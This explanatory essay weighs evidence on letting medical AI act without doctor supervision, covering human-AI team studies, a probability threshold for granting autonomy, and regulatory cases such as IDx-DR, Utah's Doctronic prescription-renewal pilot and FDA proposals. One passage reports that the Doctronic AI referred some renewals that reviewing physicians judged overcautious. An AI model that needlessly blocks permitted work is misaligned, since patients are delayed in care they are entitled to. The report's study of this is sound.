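Both sides can find support in this table. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and on average people with AI did much better than people without it. A hospital needs that comparison if nobody may use AI without a doctor. The essay argues that AI alone should be an option, so it instead compares the combination with AI alone. In tasks where AI alone already outperformed people, adding a person lost much of that advantage.

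In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

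The experiments ended in June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the numbers may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes it unlikely that the loss was limited to older AI.

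Neither analysis shows that every arrangement of doctor and AI must fail. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance, but the 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work.

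The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), the review found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone, or than whichever of the two did better separately. This finding is weaker than the essay's argument requires, because a doctor who adds nothing to the AI's accuracy may be a waste of money but does not make care worse.

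Chess, another of the essay's examples, suggests that the change can take years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. AI alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017, which implies that for some time before then a weaker human could still improve a stronger machine.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Emanuel gives a simple reason why supervision should eventually do harm. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that as AI gets better, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be introducing an error than catching one. The final error rate is

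e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s,

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The doctor helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s. The table assumes that the doctor corrects half of the AI's errors.

| AI's accuracy | The doctor helps if they spoil fewer than |
|---|---|
| 56% | 2 in 5 right answers |
| 80% | 1 in 8 |
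| 95% | 1 in 38 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 2,000 |

Emanuel's example was an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and hardly any doctor could supervise that without making the results worse. But AMIE's first suggestion was right for 56% of the patients in the Boston clinic, and at that level even an error-prone supervisor would help. The formula also counts all errors equally. A doctor who wrongly changes ten minor prescriptions but catches one missed case of meningitis has improved care, even though the error rate has gone up.

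### Ignoring good advice and following bad

Doctors have made both kinds of mistake in experiments. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, but showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. According to epocrates, the essay treats radiology as the exception where humans and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Rajpurkar's result fits the essay's general rule better than this exception.

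Doctors also follow AI when it is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians whose accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw deliberately biased predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used barely helped. In a later trial in Lahore, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, then worked through six written cases. Those whose AI gave three flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout. In one of the flawed suggestions, the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with a test result that the doctors had never received.

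Such results weaken the belief that a doctor's approval makes AI safe, but they do not support removing the doctor, because an AI acting alone would have carried out all three flawed suggestions. Supervision is probably worst in the places that need it most. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the scholar Price warns that rushed clinicians have little time to check carefully, especially in poorly funded settings.

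Changing how doctors and AI work together can help. In a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, those who used an AI designed for collaboration outscored those with conventional resources by 9.9 points when the AI gave its opinion first and by 6.8 when it went second, according to *From Tool to Teammate*. However, Bihorac points out that an AI that had already seen the doctor's three diagnoses repeated all of them in 48% of exchanges, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is little use as a check on them. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves mathematically that if the human's and the AI's errors are too closely correlated, no way of combining their answers can beat the better of the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore favours combining judgments that the human and the AI have made independently.

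Rajpurkar would instead have the AI read the scans it was confident about and doctors read the rest. The AI could then work autonomously on some patients' scans without the assumption that it is better than doctors for all patients.

On a few tasks, doctors and AI together still do better than either alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals gave high marks for medical validity to about 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone and 53% of those that AI wrote alone. Doctors have to explain options to dying patients, though the essay's five tasks don't include this.

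### Simulated patients and real outcomes

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects that some of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradict the essay's conclusion (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). His example of a contradiction appears to be the Oxford experiment. But a simulation can be blinded, and the specialists who judged AMIE's management plans did not know who had written them. His main complaint is still sound. The cardiologist Eric Topol makes it too, writing that the claim of AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

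Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are scarce, and says the cause is a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. That is a fair explanation for the shortage of trials of AI alone. The studies in Kenya and Boston went ahead under existing rules, but both kept a clinician in charge.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler do cite one sizeable study of real patients. Patients at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, described their symptoms to an AI in a structured online chat before they saw a physician by video. Across 461 visits, judges rated 77.1% of the AI's treatment recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians did worse even though they had access to the AI's recommendations, but the physicians may not have read them.

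Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes important limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory or urinary, and the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. Withholding a recommendation in such cases is useful, but someone still has to treat those patients. The result is good evidence that AI can advise well on common infections after questioning the patient itself, but much weaker evidence about medicine in general.

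Ranji accepts that AI can improve measurable processes but doubts that patients will benefit as much. He adds that quality scores often miss trust, communication and unintended harm. He cites the Kenyan trial as his example, but an advocate of autonomy could use the same trial to defend the essay. Clinicians in the trial were free to reject the AI's advice and often did, so the advocate could argue that they wasted good advice. The trial does not firmly support either reading, because it had no group in which the AI acted alone.

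Ranji's objection also applies to the case against doctors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home were prescribed medicines that experts consider inappropriate for their age. That is a process measure and does not show how many of those people were harmed.

### Who turns a patient into a case?

*‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026) describes Robert Wachter, who told National Public Radio about the patient advised to try ivermectin, as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, but objects that real patients do not supply one. They "usually don't know what elements of a case are important", so a doctor has to question them and turn a muddled story into a clear problem before anyone can solve it. He cites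 the Oxford experiment, in which chatbots did far worse with lay users than when given complete written cases.

*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who call the Oxford experiment "just a bad study" because its participants were describing someone else's illness. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so, whereas a participant reading a script might type "bad headache". They add that AMIE took better histories from actors than doctors did, and that the AI at Cedars-Sinai gathered information from real patients itself.

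Their criticism that participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have is reasonable, and SymptomAI's results support the view that a chatbot can recover missing facts by asking for them. But this criticism explains only part of the Oxford result. More than half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when participants had to pick it out and decide what to do. Real patients are also laypeople, and they have to make the same choice while ill. The study therefore remains good evidence against giving people a list of possibilities, but it is weaker evidence against a system that conducts the interview and gives one clear instruction.

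Wachter now agrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy case into a clear problem. His remaining objection is that they undervalue the other things doctors do. He compares doctors to doormen, saying that a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover too late that he did more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, while doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They also compare supervised AI to cars with safety features, and say those cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

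The 12 million figure shows that doctors have plenty of room to improve, but there is no matching figure for an AI treating the same patients. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose people, and that getting better data is one reason to run the studies. Waymo's cars have driven on public roads without a driver, so researchers can count their crashes per mile, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI doctor.

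### When the alternative is a long wait

For many people, the choice is between AI and waiting. In *As a family doc, I’m not ready to surrender*, Ryan McCormick (2026), a family doctor who opposes replacing doctors with AI, reports that his next available telemedicine appointment is a month away and his next in-person one is three to four months away. He concludes that primary care needs to expand. He may be right, but training more doctors takes years, so it won't help someone who is ill this month.

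The advocates' best argument is that AI can help people with a long wait for a doctor, even if it is worse than the doctor. Suppose 1,000 people face a three-month wait and 20 of them have an illness that cannot wait. A doctor would recognise 18 of the 20. Without advice, eight of the 20 would go to emergency care. If a chatbot raised that number to 12, it would do much worse than the doctor but would spare four people a dangerous delay.

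The people harmed by delay are also missing from the public debate. Someone whose cancer spreads before a first appointment cannot know whether an AI would have caught it, so they have no testimonial to give. A chatbot's fatal mistake may leave a transcript, and Emanuel expects the public to be "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". A regulator who counts only the deaths that people blame on AI will therefore be too slow to approve it.

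But a poor system can still be worse than nothing. If the chatbot in the example reassured people so much that only six of the 20 went to hospital, it would have kept two people at home who would otherwise have gone. People without a doctor also have friends, search engines and their own judgment. In the Oxford experiment, those who relied on such help chose the right level of care about as often as those with a chatbot. Newer models may do better, but advocates need to show that they do, rather than assume that any competent-sounding advice is an improvement.

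The argument from access also supports less than the essay claims. It could justify offering AI alone to people who would otherwise go without care. That is close to what Wachter, according to the essay, expects AI-only care to be, which is "economy class" medicine. But Emanuel and his co-authors think AI alone will provide the best care available for these tasks, even for patients with a good doctor.

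### Tasks, and someone to answer for them

Better studies could settle whether AI can question patients reliably, whether doctors' overrides do more harm than good, and whether either affects how long people live, but not what patients are owed. Whyte replied to Emanuel that "medicine is not a collection of tasks." He also asked Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. Most people might say no today, but that preference could change if they knew that the AI saved more lives.

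A more careful version comes from the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. Rodman was a senior author of the study in which o1 outperformed two doctors on emergency records, so he has no need to deny that AI can diagnose. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that somebody must answer for the choice. They also claim that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Researchers could test whether this difference produces better decisions, but it is a question of values whether a patient is entitled to a person who takes responsibility even if the decisions are slightly worse.

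Human contact need not come from a doctor. Prasad guesses that an oncologist might spend 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and suggests that a nurse with a good bedside manner could have many of them. Emanuel expects empathy to become a larger part of medical training. The two sides agree more on the value of kindness than on who should make the decisions.

The disagreement about values also affects the evidence. One of the essay's five tasks is prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines, which a study can score easily. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", because many patients have several illnesses or want something the guideline's writers did not consider. If an 85-year-old refuses a drug that would lengthen her life but leave her too dizzy to walk, a doctor who respects her decision may lose a point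 to an AI that prescribes it.

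## Weighing the evidence for a step up in autonomy

Companies are already asking for permission to let AI renew prescriptions, so regulators can't wait for advocates and critics to agree. Regulators usually have to decide whether one system, doing one task, may move a step closer to acting without a person's approval, rather than choose between doctors and AI in general.

### Four levels

| What the system does | What an error costs | How soon someone notices | Whether anyone can undo it |
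|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a patient | Anything from a wasted trip to a death, depending on what the patient does | Often never | Only if the patient gets other advice in time |
| Drafts for a clinician's approval | A little of the clinician's time, or as much as a doctor's own mistake if the clinician misses it | Usually before it reaches the patient | Yes, if the clinician catches it |
| Acts, with later review | Harm to the patient until the review | Within hours or weeks | Yes, if the harm develops more slowly than the review |
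| Acts alone | Harm to this patient and to similar patients treated since | When someone falls ill or an auditor looks | Sometimes not |

Informing patients may not be the safest level of autonomy, even though the AI decides nothing, because a clinician may not check its advice. When ChatGPT Health told an asthma patient to see a doctor in a day or two, only the patient was in a position to question the advice. AI Consult advised a clinical officer, who had examined the patient and could reject the advice.

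The task matters as much as the level of autonomy. A system that wrongly renews an allergy tablet does little damage, and the next doctor can stop the drug. If it wrongly renews a blood thinner for someone with a new stomach ulcer, the patient could bleed to death before anybody reviews the decision.

### How sure a regulator should be

Let p be the probability that a system is at least as good at its task as the care people get now. If it is, letting it take the step brings patients a gain, G, such as quicker or cheaper treatment. If it is worse, they suffer a loss, L. The expected benefit of granting the step is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

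p > L ÷ (L + G).

If the loss would be three times the gain, the regulator should be at least 75% sure. If it would be 20 times the gain, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

Refusing permission also deprives patients of a benefit, which the rule represents as G. This benefit may be much larger for people who would otherwise wait months for a doctor. If L is 20 and G rises from 1 to 5, the threshold falls from 95% to 80%. Two people who agree about how good a system is can therefore disagree about whether to allow it if they use different values of G.

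A regulator can estimate p by starting with the odds before seeing any evidence and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratios in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the system is good enough | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Testimonials | 1.05 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| Beats doctors on vignettes | 2 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
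| Does well in a prospective comparison with usual care | 5 | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |

A 91% probability is high enough to justify giving the system an easily reversed step up in autonomy, which requires 75%, but not a grave one, which requires 95%. The probability would be too low for either step without the prospective comparison, but removing the testimonials would not change it.

The vignette result has a likelihood ratio of 2 because many bad systems would also do well on written cases. Suppose 80% of good systems and 40% of bad ones would. The prospective comparison is harder for a bad system to pass, so suppose 75% of good systems and 15% of bad ones would do well in it. A poor result would then have a likelihood ratio of 25/85 and would cut the probability that the system is good from 68% to 38%. A regulator who asks for a prospective study has to be willing to act on such a result.

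### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. This means that among equally good systems, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass the next, and the same is true among bad systems.

Vignette audits can easily break this condition. If five teams test a chatbot on the same 45 published cases, a model that has memorised the answers will pass all five tests, so the five results together might be little stronger evidence than one. A regulator who doubled the odds for each pass would still get 32 to 1, or 97%, which is enough for the grave step.

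It is better to ask how much more likely a good system is than a bad one to produce the new result, given all the earlier results. The two studies of AI Consult used different judges but tested the same tool in the same company's clinics. Both found better diagnoses in the notes, which is stronger evidence than one study alone but weaker than the same finding from two unrelated studies.

### What zero errors can prove

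A system can be as good as doctors on average and still make a few disastrous mistakes. Before a grave step, a regulator therefore also needs a limit on the rate of serious errors. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If an AI makes no serious errors in 250 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 across 100,000 patients. With none in 3,000 cases, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or 100 serious errors across the same number of patients.

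Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the alternative. If doctors made a serious error in 0.5% of such cases, 600 cases in which the system made none would be enough to suggest that it was no worse.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 clean cases is 2.4% instead of 1.2%. The rule also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test, so 3,000 easy cases provide little evidence about hard ones.

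### Retinal screening without a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a step up in autonomy in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. IDx-DR was the first device the agency had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months.

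Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues published the evidence in 2018. Their trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes after brief training. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and its grades served as the reference standard.

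Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87% sensitivity) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621 (90% specificity). The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%. With only 198 such cases, the true sensitivity could have been as low as about 82%.

The trial tested IDx-DR in the clinics where it would be used, with the kind of staff who would operate it, on patients whose diagnosis was still in doubt. That avoided the worst flaw that Lijmer and colleagues found in studies of diagnostic tests. But the trial did not compare the software with doctors or measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

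The software missed 25 people, but the permission was still reasonable. This disease usually worsens slowly, so the next screening may catch a missed case in time, and a false alarm leads only to a specialist's examination. The FDA said at the time that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Because the expected harm from errors was modest and the expected benefit of wider screening was large, the standard of evidence could be fairly low, and a prospective trial had met it.

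### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties had signed the agreement in October 2025.

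The agreement runs for 12 months and covers about 190 drugs for common conditions. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It must refer complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

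The three phases move the system through the levels of autonomy.

| Phase | Original size | What physicians review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Drafts for approval |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | Acts, with later review |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Close to acting alone |

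The state later changed the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it can move on. This is an improvement, because the original terms could have let a group move on after very few renewals. If one renewal in 20 had been for a blood thinner, the first 250 would have included about 12. Even if none of those had a serious error, the serious error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 22%.

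The company's initial evidence came from comparing its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent care visits by video or phone, a different task from renewing prescriptions. It reported that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the state's Department of Commerce. Company scientists wrote the paper, and nobody had reviewed it independently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Even if the figures are right, diagnosing a sore throat differs from deciding whether a blood thinner is still safe, so the study's likelihood ratio for renewals should be not much above 1.

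Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state could answer that the first phase was a safe way to collect that data, because a physician approved every prescription.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of cases and overcautious in the rest.

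The 91% agreement rate means little unless we compare it with what a careless system would score. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 655 renewals that physicians agreed with, and passed on about 87 others that they thought it had passed on needlessly. If physicians would have renewed those 87 too, a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. The AI therefore seems to have been separating simple requests from doubtful ones.

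The pilot also produced a more favorable figure, with 97% of the recommended renewals considered appropriate by either the first physician or a second one. But the second physician looked only at cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also send a second physician some of the renewals the first had approved.

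All these physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, they might not have known anything was missing. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. On a published risk scale, Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, so its safety record reflects the combined work of the AI and a physician.

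Officials have reacted sensibly to the AI's caution. The office wrote in the results, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce that caution.

### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to News From The States, they argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the dose, look for side effects and check for new drug interactions, and that without these checks patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

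The state refused, and its officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answers the objection for the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen once the AI could renew prescriptions by itself. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

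The board may be too generous to doctors in its comparison. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than current practice. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI is more thorough.

The second phase matters most for safety, and accounts of it differ. The signed agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 renewals afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals or in another 1,000, the limit on the error rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.24%. With a 10% sample, they would review only 100 more renewals, and the limit would fall to about 0.86%.

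Responsibility is also less clear than the state suggests. In its answers to the public, the state stresses that someone is accountable because a licensed physician's name is on every renewal. But the 2025 agreement protects physicians from professional discipline if they acted only as the named prescriber and had no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover.

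### A licence for AI

Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about how much doctors add to AI, but they and the health economist Alon Bergman have proposed a way to license it. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA on 29 April 2026, concerns systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. For example, the licence could let it question patients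 and suggest next steps, but require a clinician to be involved in any prescription.

The exams would probably exclude few of today's leading systems, because they test written cases and a version of ChatGPT had already reached a passing score in 2023. Nearly all the useful evidence would come from the supervised period, so the number of cases in it matters a great deal. Clinicians would also need to record the AI's decision before correcting it, or the results would show only how well clinician and AI worked together.

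The proposal would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to certify systems and charge developers fees. Its certificates would bind the states. Bergman also wants each hospital to test a system on its own patients, and cites Epic's sepsis alert as the reason.

The idea of a licence is older than this proposal. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) raised it in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, while Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe without human approval. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine, offers a rival version in its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). This model bill for states would license AI either to inform or to act autonomously, sort tasks by risk, and forbid rules that protect the incomes of human clinicians. Forbidding such rules is fair, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a regulator should demand.

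### What the FDA is considering

The FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Doctronic regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which writes its own answers. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency would judge risk by how independently the AI acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. These correspond roughly to the level of autonomy and to L.

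The FDA is considering two kinds of evidence before a product goes on sale. The first is benchmark testing, which Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares to a doctor's board exam. The tests would cover medical knowledge, analysis, communication, safety and performance across different groups of patients. The second is clinical confirmation, which could range from running the AI on old records to a silent trial or a prospective study. These methods differ greatly in the strength of the evidence they provide, so the choice of method matters more than the exam.

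The paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. It notes that a fully autonomous product may need a different comparison from one that works with a doctor. The median clinician is a reasonable standard where patients can see a doctor, but it would exclude a system that is slightly worse than a typical doctor, even if that system is much better than no doctor.

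The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense under the threshold rule when monitoring reduces the loss from a mistake by allowing someone to correct it before it does much harm. That is possible with a slow disease or a mild drug, but not when the AI tells a patient with a heart attack to stay at home. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

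None of this is policy. FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper sets no expectations about evidence. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice.

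### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk. Its standing policy is also that regulators should weigh possible benefits against possible harm, an approach similar to the threshold rule. In June 2026 its members adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

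The AMA wants Congress to prohibit mental health chatbots from diagnosing or treating patients. A tool that did either would face FDA review, even if it carried a disclaimer, according to Medical Economics.

The licensing proposal would let an AI system move beyond a doctor's supervision, but the AMA holds that this supervision should be permanent. Better trial results would not be enough to persuade the AMA to let AI practise alone, because its position depends partly on the value judgment that a physician should answer for each patient's care.

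Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other health care groups are asking the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Developers know their models best, but a hospital may find a problem in its own patients that the developer's tests missed, as happened with Epic's sepsis alert, so neither can evaluate these tools adequately alone.

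### When to take permission back

| Arrangement | What would end or limit permission |
|---|---|
| IDx-DR | The maker must report serious injuries, and the FDA can order a recall |
| Doctronic in Utah | The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason |
| Utah's pilots for new treatment | A severe adverse event brings back full physician review |
| Proposed AI licence | The licence expires after one or two years unless renewed |
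| FDA discussion paper | Undecided, with repeat testing and checks on samples among the options |

Utah's newer pilots have the clearest trigger for returning control to physicians. One lets an AI made by Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. The company must report any severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every prescription. To gain more autonomy, the AI must first agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should make it stop.

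Doctronic's signed agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. Officials are completely free to cancel the agreement, but without a fixed trigger, they have to decide how much harm is too much after thousands of people have come to rely on the service.

The threshold rule can set in advance the point at which a system loses autonomy. In the invented example, the system had odds of 10.5 to 1 and permission for a reversible step that required 75%, or 3 to 1. If monitoring then finds a cluster of errors four times as likely from a bad system as from a good one, the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, or 72%. A clinician should then approve the system's work again until new evidence raises the odds above 3 to 1.
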